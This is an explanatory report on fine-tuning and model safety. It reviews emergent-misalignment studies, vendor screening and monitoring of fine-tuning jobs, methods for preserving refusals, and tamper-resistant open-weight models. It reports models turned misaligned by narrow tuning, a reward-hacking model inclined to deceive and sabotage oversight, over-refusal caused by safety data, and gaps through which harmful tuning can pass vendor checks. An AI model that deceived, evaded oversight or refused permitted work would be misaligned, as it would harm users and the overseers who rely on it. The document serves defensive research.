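Small models can show the effect too. Wang and colleagues describe work by Turner and colleagues, who tested models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single matrix, the smallest possible, could produce misalignment.

The original insecure code has a weaker effect on open models. Betley and colleagues reported a misalignment rate of 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found a similar rate using the same recipe. It also found that emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models depends on the training method, so a result from a LoRA adapter may not hold for full fine-tuning.

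The starting model also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varies considerably between questions, and that the model's internal state on a question before narrow tuning helps predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. Gentler training may therefore help less here than it does with refusals.

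A well-meaning user is unlikely to train on thousands of deliberately wrong answers, but might have a dataset with many mistakes. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong or when 75% of the code answers were insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the answers were incorrect, even though no misaligned answers appeared in the tests at that level.

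A related risk of reinforcement fine-tuning is that a faulty grader can reward cheating. Wang and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but was more inclined to deceive and to sabotage oversight. A user who checked only for openly malicious answers would have missed these tendencies.

### How reliable are the misalignment rates?

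The percentages depend heavily on what counts as a misaligned answer. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts, many of which invite misaligned answers, such as requests for quick money or for opinions about the worst things in humans. The rates therefore don't measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. GPT-4o itself graded the answers, using a stricter rubric than Betley and colleagues had used. For instance, a wish for more power no longer counted as misaligned unless it was malicious or illegal. The researchers read samples of the answers with high misalignment scores to confirm that most were misaligned, which catches false alarms but not misaligned answers that the grader missed.

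Incoherent answers are another difficulty. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports a rate of 6.6% among coherent answers in its repeat of the Qwen experiment, but 4.8% among all answers, so more than a quarter of the answers were incoherent. With 400 samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 6.6% figure runs from 4.3% to 10.1%, so small differences between models mean little.

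Scoring rules can create a pattern in the results. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on subtly wrong answers showed slightly more misalignment than models trained on obviously wrong ones. But the models trained on obviously wrong answers also gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the rubric treats as incoherent. Similarly, a model trained on code sometimes answers ordinary questions with code, which lowers its misalignment score because code doesn't count as misaligned.

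It is also unclear whether the harmful answers reflect lasting goals. Steering with the toxic persona feature makes the model write like a comically evil character. A model that recommends robbing a bank could be imitating a stock villain, without any stable aim that it would pursue across tasks. The advice would be harmful to a user either way, but there is much stronger evidence that these models give bad answers than that they have lasting goals.

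### Losing refusals is a different problem

A model that has lost its refusals helps when a user asks for something harmful, whereas an emergently misaligned model may suggest something harmful in reply to an innocent question. A model can have either problem without the other. Betley and colleagues trained a comparison model to accept harmful requests, and it gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions than the insecure-code model, which still refused most harmful requests.

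Wang and colleagues found further evidence in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. It scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow problems, including suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, but it wasn't broadly misaligned. After training on wrong advice it became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did. Damaged safety training can't explain that, because this model had none to damage. (In the reinforcement-learning experiments, models without safety training did become more misaligned than the others, so safety training may offer some protection there.)

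A user who tests a tuned model only with harmful requests can therefore miss emergent misalignment. The test also needs harmless questions where a malicious answer would stand out, such as how to earn money or treat a hangover.

The visible signs of emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and tuned it again on secure code. After 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which reflected a single ambiguous answer. Retraining on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, though, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to their original levels after retraining, and the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

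## How do vendors check fine-tuning on their own services?

Vendors of closed-weight models check fine-tuning at three main points. They screen the training data before the job runs, test the tuned model before the customer can use it, and filter and monitor requests once it is in use. Microsoft describes the first two checks in more detail than OpenAI or Google does. All these checks can miss harmful models and block harmless ones, and the vendors say little in their descriptions about how often either happens.

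### Accounts and settings

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through Foundry, and anyone with an Azure subscription, which is free to open, can get started. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, as of May 2026, a customer's staff with the Foundry User role can train a model, but only a Foundry Owner can deploy it. This lets a company review its employees' work, but it doesn't stop a customer who means harm, because an Owner can both train and deploy a model.

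OpenAI currently has the strictest account rule, since its wind-down shuts out new customers altogether.

Microsoft trains only LoRA adapters. Customers can set the number of passes over the training data, the size of each update and the number of examples per update. They must supply at least ten examples, in a file smaller than 512 megabytes. OpenAI also requires at least ten examples.

Ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Microsoft writes that ten examples aren't enough to noticeably influence a model's responses, which may be true of ordinary data. A cap on adapter size, such as Google's, doesn't offer much protection, since even a rank-1 adapter has produced emergent misalignment in a small open model. Vendors probably set limits on example counts and adapter size to control cost and quality.

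Microsoft tells customers to use the same system message after training as during it, because the model may otherwise perform worse. Lyu and colleagues found that training with a safety prompt can destroy most of the prompt's effect, so this advice could make a tuned model less safe.

### Screening the data

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automated check of the uploaded file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the check finds such content above a set severity, the job fails before training starts, and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Microsoft doesn't charge for a failed job. The page names GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so some details may differ for newer models.

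Microsoft runs the check in a private workspace for each customer and doesn't store the training data for this purpose. It keeps only the final decision on whether the customer can deploy the model. This protects confidential data, though it may make it harder for Microsoft to investigate a suspicious job later.

OpenAI screens training data too. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the training and test sets both go through an automated check when the job starts, and a file that passes can be reused without another delay. A customer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine-tuning blocked*, quotes the error message for a rejected file. One possible reason it lists is "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI therefore seems to tolerate a few bad examples, which makes sense because the screen will make some mistakes on large datasets.

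Less is known about Google's screening. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) reported "safety mitigations" for fine-tuning Gemini 2.0 Flash, and for fine-tuning Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's service, but didn't describe them.

Screening each example separately can catch a dataset full of instructions for violence, but it can't show the examples' combined effect on the model. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Fraser and colleagues point out that the same problem applies to GPT-4o, because OpenAI's data check looks for explicitly harmful examples. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a faulty grader can also reward bad answers even when the prompts are harmless.

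Researchers have also shown that data screening alone isn't enough to stop people who try to get past it. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) proposes an AI auditor that examines the training data and the models together.

### Testing the tuned model

After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and checks its answers for the same four kinds of harm. If the model gives harmful answers too often, Microsoft blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft doesn't charge for the training run in this case either. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters.

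Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* describes how this kind of test works in its tool for checking customers' applications. A GPT-4o model that Microsoft fine-tuned for the job writes prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Another GPT-4o model labels the risk in each answer as very low, low, medium or high. The test for tuned models uses Azure's built-in safety metrics, so it probably works similarly. If so, it has the weaknesses of other AI judges, such as missing harmful answers written in an unfamiliar style.

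Customers can't avoid the safety evaluation by pausing training early, because Microsoft creates a usable checkpoint only after the evaluation is complete. Microsoft also keeps the three most recent checkpoints from a finished job, but it is less clear whether it tests each one separately.

OpenAI has a similar test. As of June 2026, OpenAI states in *Safety checks* that it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. *Supervised fine-tuning* explains that each category of harm has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model if too many examples in one category fail. Customers can look up the results, and OpenAI advises them to also run their own tests for their particular use.

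Testing the model after training can reveal effects of the training examples in combination that the data screen misses. But a test covers only the harms its prompts address, and Microsoft's four categories don't explicitly include fraud, malicious code or dangerous medical advice. A test built from provocative prompts may also miss emergent misalignment, which shows up in answers to innocent questions.

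The pass threshold can also hide a narrow failure. Suppose a test has 200 prompts about violence, four of them about one particular topic, and the tuned model answers those four badly and the rest well. Its failure rate is 2%, which may be below the threshold even though it fails every time on that topic. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

### Filters and monitoring in use

Once the customer deploys the model, Microsoft filters prompts and answers for the same four kinds of harm, at medium severity by default. It also checks prompts for attempts to get around the model's safeguards. These *Default safety policies* apply to all models in its Azure OpenAI service except Whisper, which transcribes speech.

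Fine-tuning leaves these filters unchanged. If a tuned model no longer refuses a violent request, the input filter may still block the request, or the output filter may block the answer. But Microsoft's data screen, model test and main content filters all check for the same kinds of harm. Polite instructions for fraud could pass all three, much as the toxicity detectors in Qi and colleagues' comparison missed most of the harmful answers.

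Microsoft also lets customers configure these filters, so a tuned model may have weaker protection in use than it would by default.

Monitoring covers a longer period and can lead to action against the customer. For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI uses a classifier to sort requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. It may also delay an answer while it runs further checks, or block an individual end user.

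It isn't clear how much of this applies to tuned models. OpenAI wrote the process for GPT-5 and later models, but its remaining fine-tuning customers apparently use the older GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI says more generally that it may block accounts that break its safety policies. Enforcement against individual end users currently focuses on suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

Google describes its ordinary monitoring in the Google Cloud document *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. It uses automated classifiers to look for abuse. If something needs investigation, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read the flagged ones. Google may then ask the customer for an explanation, and it can suspend or end access if the abuse is severe or continues.

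The Flash models that Google's customers can tune probably come under this process, since the stricter rules are for certain frontier models. The process has two gaps that matter for tuned models. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from prompt logging by default. Google also stores only the prompts, so an employee may see nothing wrong when a misaligned model gives a harmful answer to an innocent question.

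Suspension is a strong penalty on a closed service because the customer can't take the tuned model elsewhere. Deleting a tuned model is more complicated. Microsoft removes a tuned model's deployment after 15 days without use, but the customer can deploy the model again. Customers can also copy a tuned model to another region, and deleting the original doesn't delete the copy. A company that finds a fault in its model therefore has to track down every copy.

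### Google's labels for end users

Many customers build products on a vendor's model and have thousands of users of their own. If one of those users breaks the rules, the vendor may suspend the whole customer. In November 2026 Google Cloud made a label called `safety_identifier` generally available to help avoid this. The customer attaches an anonymised ID for the end user to each request, so Google can trace a violation to that user. OpenAI has a similar feature, which it recommends but doesn't require.

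The label identifies who sent a request but doesn't test the model or make its answers safer. It also depends on the customer supplying accurate IDs and stopping blocked users from opening new accounts.

Google's announcement covers two standard ways of sending prompts to Gemini, as well as requests to Veo, its video model, but doesn't mention tuned models. The label may work for a tuned Gemini model that customers call in the same way, but they should check before relying on it.

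Some of Google's general rules for labels could also cause problems. Google Cloud's *Custom metadata labels*, in a version that predates the safety label, warns that labels in the request body are ignored for requests using Provisioned Throughput. It also says Google may drop a label without notice once it has had more than 1,000 different values. An app that gives each user a separate ID would exceed that limit with its 1,001st user. Google may have exempted the safety label, since it would otherwise be of little use to large apps.

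### How well do the checks work?

Microsoft's description of its data and model checks doesn't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and neither do OpenAI's and Google's descriptions of their monitoring. Without both rates, a check is hard to judge, because a vendor can catch more harmful jobs simply by rejecting more jobs overall.

Vendors can't just make their thresholds for rejecting jobs stricter, because even a small false-alarm rate can affect many customers when harmful jobs are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are harmful, and a vendor's checks catch 90% of them but also reject 2% of the harmless jobs. The vendor stops 90 harmful jobs and 1,998 harmless ones, or about 22 harmless jobs for each harmful one. If it can cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% without missing more harmful jobs, it rejects only about 100 harmless ones.

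Several checks should help if they don't all miss the same things. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that defences at one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks at another. Vendors therefore have reason to check the data, the tuned model and its use, preferably for more kinds of harm than Microsoft's four categories cover.

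### The cost to honest customers

Some customers need harmful material in their training data. A company that wants a model to recognise violent posts has to train it on examples, and a mental-health service may need conversations about self-harm. The data check can reject such files even when the customer is training the model to respond safely.

Ayala (2025) reported on Microsoft's forum, in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, that a fine-tuning job had failed because Microsoft's check of the training data found violence, apparently in 70 examples. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier that needed those examples, so removing them wasn't a useful option. The organisation had Microsoft's approval to modify the content filters on deployed models, and Ayala asked whether that approval could extend to the training check. Microsoft's documentation suggests not,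 because customers can't modify that check's thresholds.

Cybersecurity companies may have more trouble fine-tuning models at OpenAI than at Microsoft. Code that exploits a software flaw doesn't fit any of Microsoft's four categories of harm, but OpenAI's error message refers to its usage policies, which cover more kinds of harm. OpenAI has a special access programme for beneficial work in the life sciences. It says the programme gives access to a less restricted version of its services, but doesn't mention exemptions for training data.

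Customers can also struggle to tell why a job failed. The customer who posted *Fine-tuning blocked* had run the dataset through OpenAI's public moderation model, which flagged nothing. The same file had worked for GPT-3.5 but failed for several newer models. If this account is accurate, OpenAI checks training data with more than its public moderation model, so customers can't fully test their data in advance.

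Results can also change over time. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini model had passed OpenAI's safety test, but a new one trained with the same data, settings and seed had failed. The data consisted of requests for data analysis and plans for carrying them out. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying rejected jobs.

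These complaints are unverified, and people whose jobs ran smoothly had little reason to post. The complaints show what kinds of mistakes may happen, but not how common they are. Microsoft doesn't charge for rejected jobs, but the customer has still spent time preparing the data. A customer who can't wait, or can't remove the rejected examples, may have to tune an open-weight model on their own machines, where none of these checks apply.

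## Can users keep or add safety when they fine-tune?

Users can often keep most of a model's refusals when they fine-tune it, and the simplest way is to add safety examples to the training data. With an open-weight model, they can also change how the training works or repair the model afterwards. In tests, several of these methods brought the harmfulness rate back to about its level before fine-tuning, with little loss in task performance. But too much safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests, and teaching a model new values is much harder than preserving refusals it already has.

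### Adding safety examples to the data

A safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal or another safe answer. When the training data includes refusals, the SFT loss rises if the model stops refusing.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned early LLaMA and Falcon models that had no safety training on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca mixed with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. A LLaMA model fine-tuned without any safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples (roughly 2% to 5% of the mix) made it much less harmful, and its scores on general tests hardly changed.

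With 2,000 safety examples, though, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. It had apparently learned to react to alarming words.

Most users now start from a model that already has safety training. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned three such models on seven ordinary tasks, including maths, code and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples. The safety examples came from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table gives the average harmfulness rate after tuning.

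| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| With random BeaverTails examples | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| With chosen BeaverTails examples | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| With random Aegis examples | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| With chosen Aegis examples | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

So "safety data" can make a model much less safe. The researchers blame noisy examples in BeaverTails. Their method, DataRx, picks only refusals of harmful requests, while the random samples were not restricted this way, so part of its advantage probably comes from leaving out bad answers. That can't explain the whole advantage, because a rival method that also kept only refusals reached 27.9% on Llama with BeaverTails. Of the seven methods tested in that setting, only DataRx did better than adding nothing. Task accuracy generally stayed within about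 two percentage points.

DataRx looks for requests that the model mishandles. It compares the model's internal state on its own answer with its state on the dataset's refusal, and selects the examples where the two differ most. This needs access to the weights, but a cruder version doesn't. The researchers also sorted harmful requests by whether the model already refused them, and used the same stock refusal as the training answer for every request. Training on the requests the model had answered unsafely gave lower harmfulness rates in all three models. A customer of a closed-weight service could sort requests the same way, but sending hundreds of harmful requests may trigger the vendor's monitoring, and the vendor's data check may reject the training file.

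That study used only harmless task data. Mixing in safety examples only slows the damage when the data is deliberately harmful. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful examples. After five passes through the data, the model's harmfulness rate was 95.5% without safety examples and 25.4% with them. After 20 passes, the rate with safety examples had risen to 64.7%.

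### Needless refusals

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) varied the amount of safety data and found that adding more tends to bring diminishing gains and more needless refusals. The proportions in the data mix seem to matter as much as the number of refusal examples.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) shows this happening during the development of a small Brazilian Portuguese model. The developers added many more refusals to the training data but kept the same number of general examples, so the share of general examples fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and needless refusals nearly doubled. That increase is a rough figure because they tested these versions on only 34 harmless prompts. Restoring the proportion of general examples fixed most of the problem, but the model still turned away people who wanted to help a friend in crisis until the developers added more good answers to such requests.

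Training on harmless examples that resemble harmful ones also helps by reducing refusals of harmless prompts. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on harmful prompts and safe answers refused 74% to 84% of harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks. Adding an equal number of harmless lookalikes to the training data lowered this to 30% to 51%, which would still annoy many users. It also made the model modestly less safe. On one set of disguised harmful requests, for example, the harmfulness rate rose from 2.1% to 5.1%.

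The wording of the safe answers also affects how often a model refuses needlessly. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared answers that contained only a refusal, only the reasons against helping, or both. Models trained on the reasons alone made fewer needless refusals at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples, plausibly because a stock apology can follow any prompt with a frightening word in it, whereas a reason has to fit the request.

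*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried 15 combinations of safety examples and harmless lookalikes, and got the best balance with 1,200 of each. Equal numbers look like a sensible starting point, but the right amount will vary with the model and the task.

### Changing the training itself

Someone who controls the training program can build safety into the quantity that training minimises:

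$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{safety}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the user's data, $L_{\text{safety}}$ is the loss on a set of safety examples, and $\lambda$ sets how much the safety loss counts. Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult. Zhang and colleagues tried various weights on Llama 3.1 8B for four kinds of task and found that the ranges that worked for different tasks sometimes barely overlapped. Many weights worked for code, but only a few worked for maths.

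Their alternative is to remove the part of each update that conflicts with safety. Suppose that a model had only two weights. Training on the task calls for the update $g = (3, -1)$, and the direction that strengthens refusals is $s = (0, 1)$. The product $g \cdot s = 3 \times 0 + (-1) \times 1 = -1$ is negative, which means that the update would weaken refusals. Subtracting the conflicting part gives

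$$g' = g - (g \cdot s)\,s = (3, -1) + (0, 1) = (3, 0)$$

The model still moves 3 units in the direction that affects only the task. If the update had been $(3, 1)$, the product would have been positive and the method would have left the update unchanged. Adding a fixed multiple of $s$ is less precise. Adding $0.5\,s$ to the original update gives $(3, -0.5)$, which still weakens refusals, while adding $2\,s$ gives $(3, 1)$, which may strengthen them more than the user wants.

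In a real model, Zhang and colleagues re-estimate the safety direction at every step from a single safety example, and remove about ten directions in each block of weights. This interferes little with learning tasks such as maths and code, because their gradients spread over many directions, while those for refusals concentrate in a few. After training on harmful examples, all three models they tested had harmfulness rates within half a percentage point of their starting rates. After training on maths, Mistral's rate was 1.8%, compared with 23.6% for the untuned model. That could be a real gain, or the model may have become more inclined to refuse in general. Task scores and exam questions wouldn't reveal such a change.

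Adaptive regularisation, the method of Goel and colleagues, varies the restraint according to the risk of the examples in hand:

$$L_t = (1 - \beta_t)\, L_{\text{task}} + \beta_t\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta_t$ ranges from 0.1 for examples that look safe to 0.9 for those that look dangerous. The risk score comes from either an AI judge or a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state before the model writes anything. With a risk score of 0.25, $\beta_t$ is $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.3$, so training still gives the task more weight.

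Goel and colleagues tested five models on purely harmful data and on Alpaca with 1% to 9% harmful examples mixed in. In the mixed tests, the rate was between 63% and 95% after ordinary training and between 1% and 9% with their method. The method worked less well on Qwen models trained to adopt an unconditionally obedient identity, cutting Qwen2.5 7B's rate only from 22.8% to 16.0%.

The evidence on usefulness is less convincing. Three of the five models did better at school maths with adaptive regularisation than with any other fine-tuning method in the study, but most still did worse than before fine-tuning. If maths training makes a model worse at maths, any method that keeps it close to its starting point will look good on both safety and accuracy. A fairer test would use a task that the starting model does badly.

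A user can also remove whole examples instead of parts of updates. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores every training example by whether its update points against safety, using much the same product as in the two-weight case. It measures safety by how much more likely the model is to start its reply to a harmful request with "I" than with "Sure". GradShield trains the model once and tests it. If the model fails, GradShield drops the worst-scoring examples and trains again. Scoring takes about as much computation as one extra pass through the data. The method may work less well for models whose refusals don't begin with a stock phrase.

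### Repairing a model after training

Repairing a model after fine-tuning suits users who discover the damage late. Safe LoRA, a 2024 method, edits the finished adapter. It subtracts the pretrained model's weights from the safety-trained model's weights to find the directions in which safety training moved them. Where the adapter's change to the weights, $BA$, points too far from those directions, Safe LoRA replaces that change with its projection onto them. The method needs both versions of the model, so it works only if the developer has published the pretrained version.

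Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, found that Safe LoRA helped only a little when they tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on data containing harmful examples. Their own repair takes place during quantisation, the compression of a model to fewer bits per number. They adjust the compression so that harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different internal states again. It takes under 40 minutes on one gaming card for a 7-billion-parameter model. (The comparison comes from the developers of the rival method, who had every reason to set theirs up well.)

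The repair that takes the least compute is a short corrective run. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) retrained fine-tuned models on a single harmful question paired with a refusal, which took one or two minutes. For a Llama model tuned on 100 harmful examples, this cut the rate of harmful responses from 95.5% back to zero. Mistral's rate fell from 98.5% to 16.4% and Qwen's from 98.8% to 10.0%, both slightly below their levels before the harmful tuning. They also repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, using ten examples because that was the minimum allowed. The results agree with the quick recoveries that Guo and colleagues saw.

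The table sets the methods side by side. The arrows run from ordinary fine-tuning to fine-tuning with the method.

| Method | Model and training data | Harmful answers | Task score | Open to customers of a closed-weight service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing conflicting updates | Llama 3.1 8B, database code | 28.5% → 0% | 98.3 → 98.0 | No |
| Removing conflicting updates | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful examples | 95.5% → 1.9% | No task | No |
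| Adaptive regularisation | Five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, harmful examples | 96–97% → 2–9% | No task | No |
| Filtering by gradient | Four ordinary tasks with harmful examples mixed in | Below 6% with the method | Preserved, by the paper's account | No, but a vendor could run it |
| Safe LoRA | Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca with 20% harmful examples | 51.0% → 41.0% | 47.9 → 46.3 | No |
| Repair during quantisation | Llama 2 7B Chat, the same data | 51.0% → 11.0% | 47.9 → 47.3 | No |
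| Single-example repair | Llama 3.1 8B, database code | 18.5% → 0% | 98.3 → 98.3 | Yes, with more examples |
| Ten-example repair | GPT-4.1, database code | 12.4% → 0% | 100.0 → 99.8 | Yes, for OpenAI's remaining customers |

The figures are comparable only within a row. The two papers on tuning Llama 3.1 8B with database code share several researchers and a dataset, yet ordinary training gave a rate of 28.5% in one and 18.5% in the other.

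Customers of a closed-weight service can't change the loss or edit the adapter. They can use better data, train for fewer passes, choose an earlier checkpoint, or run a second job on safety examples where the vendor allows it. People who run their own training can use every method in the table, and so can many Tinker users.

The tests with harmful data show whether a defence would work for a vendor, or for an honest user whose dataset contains unnoticed bad examples. Someone who has the weights and wants a harmful model can leave the defence out, so the tests don't show that it would stop them. *GradShield* excludes attacks that hide harmful behaviour behind a trigger or a cipher, which a safety test may not reveal.

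### Can users teach a model their own values?

Users can teach a model a new safety rule, but the model may apply it too broadly. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful political requests, which raised its refusal rate on them from 9% to 85%. But its refusal rate on a standard set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous also rose, from 2% to 74%. Its rate of unsafe answers on other subjects fell from 26% to 0.1%. The model seems to have learned to refuse anything that looks risky, rather than only harmful political requests.

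Other results suggest that fine-tuning teaches the form of a good answer more readily than the judgement behind it. Bianchi and colleagues found that safety examples phrased as questions protected less well against harmful requests phrased as commands than against those phrased as questions. Even their model without safety training disagreed with bigoted claims when asked for its view, but it wrote an argument for such a claim when told to. A company that checks a tuned model by asking about its values could therefore get reassuring answers from a model that behaves badly.

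Emergent misalignment shows that fine-tuning can change more than a model's style, and in principle the effects of good examples could spread as widely as those of bad ones. But the researchers who found emergent misalignment didn't choose how the bad behaviour would spread, and users who want to teach a particular value need that control. For example, a lender might want its assistant to discourage customers from borrowing more than they can repay. After training on a few hundred examples about credit cards, the assistant may give the same warning to everyone, including a customer who wants to pay off a loan early.

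Developers also don't usually publish the full set of safety examples, reward models or human judgements behind a model's refusals, so users have to write their own examples or rely on public datasets of uneven quality. A large developer also has the resources to test thousands of borderline cases, such as the friend in crisis, that a small team will discover only when a customer complains.

Much of the work then has to be repeated for the next model, and examples chosen based on one model's mistakes may not suit another. Bianchi and colleagues didn't establish whether larger models need the same number of safety examples as smaller ones. Single-example repair is encouraging because it worked on several model families, but it restores refusals the developer had already taught and doesn't add new values.

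### System prompts and filters

A system prompt works better than fine-tuning for many rules. Anyone on the team can read it, changes take effect at once, and it usually needs only light editing for the next model. But it adds tokens to every request, and determined users can sometimes talk a model out of following it. Fine-tuning is better for behavior that is easier to show with examples than to describe, such as tone or level of detail.

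Lyu and colleagues found that fine-tuning and a safety prompt work well together if the prompt stays out of the training data. In a comparison by Tan and colleagues, adding a safety prompt only after training gave an average harmfulness rate of 12.7%, compared with 37.3% for ordinary training and 30.5% for Safe LoRA. These averages cover clean data and several proportions of harmful data. Adding the prompt takes almost no extra resources, and customers of closed-weight services can do it as easily as anyone else.

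An external filter suits firm limits because fine-tuning can't weaken it and one filter can cover several models. It can block an answer but can't improve it. The methods can also be combined. Google's *safety tuning*, an older guide for developers, describes training a classifier to label each user's request, then adding instructions to the prompt based on the label. A bank could use this to add its rules on investment advice only when a customer asks about investments.

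### Testing before and after

An honest user can catch most of the problems described here by running one fixed set of prompts before and after tuning. The first run is needed because results from the tuned model alone don't show what the tuning changed.

1. Collect the prompts before training. Include plainly harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ordinary open questions where a malicious answer would stand out. Add cases for any rule of your own, including some that fall just outside it. Keep all of these out of the training data.
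2. Run them on the starting model with the system prompt and settings that the finished product will use, and save the answers.
3. Decide how many extra harmful answers and needless refusals would be too many. It's easy to be lenient once a model has done well on the task.
4. Run the same prompts on the tuned model, with the same judge and settings. If the service keeps several checkpoints, test each one that might go into use.
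5. Read every answer whose verdict changed, and a sample of the rest.

A small safety test is more informative if the user compares the model's responses to each prompt before and after tuning. Suppose they test 200 harmful prompts, and the tuned model answers ten that the original refused and refuses two that the original answered. The harmfulness rate has risen by only four percentage points. But if tuning made no difference, the 12 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as ten to two would happen only about 4% of the time. If only four prompts changed, three one way and one the other, there would be no reason to worry yet.

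If the tuned model answers too many harmful requests, the easiest fixes are to return to an earlier checkpoint, add a safety prompt, or do a short corrective training run. If it refuses too many harmless ones, the user can add more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the data and train again. After either fix, the user has to rerun the whole set of prompts, because fixing one problem often makes the other worse.

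## Can open-weight models be built to withstand harmful fine-tuning?

Developers can make an open-weight model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, but nobody has yet shown how to build one that reliably withstands it. Some researchers train the model against simulated attacks, while others keep dangerous knowledge out of its pretraining data. Filtering the data has held up better so far, though the evidence comes from fairly small models and one field, biology.

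*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that a vendor's safeguards outside the model, such as moderation, monitoring and access controls, don't apply once the weights are open. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies. Any protection therefore has to be in the weights and survive whatever the user does to them.

A defence would be useful even if it only kept honest users from weakening refusals by accident. Stopping someone who means harm is much harder, because they can privately try as many methods as they like and need to succeed only once.

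### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard to the model and then rehearses harmful fine-tuning in two nested loops:

1. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps on harmful text, as an attacker might.
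2. The outer loop measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original model so that the same attack would do less damage.

If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack, the outer loop minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, L_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big) + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

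averaged over several kinds of attack. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked copy is unsafe, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high when the original has lost general ability, and the two $\lambda$s set how much each term counts.

TAR uses a shortcut because it may not be feasible to calculate exactly how a change to the original model would alter the result of 64 training steps. Suppose one weight is 2.0 in the original, the simulated attack moves it to 2.6, and the attacked copy would be safer if that weight were 0.1 lower. TAR lowers the original weight from 2.0 to 1.9, assuming the attack would still add 0.6.

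The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ turned out to matter a lot. The obvious choice is to give the attacker a high loss on harmful text, but models trained that way resisted only the first few steps of an attack and then learned the text anyway. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by maximising the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

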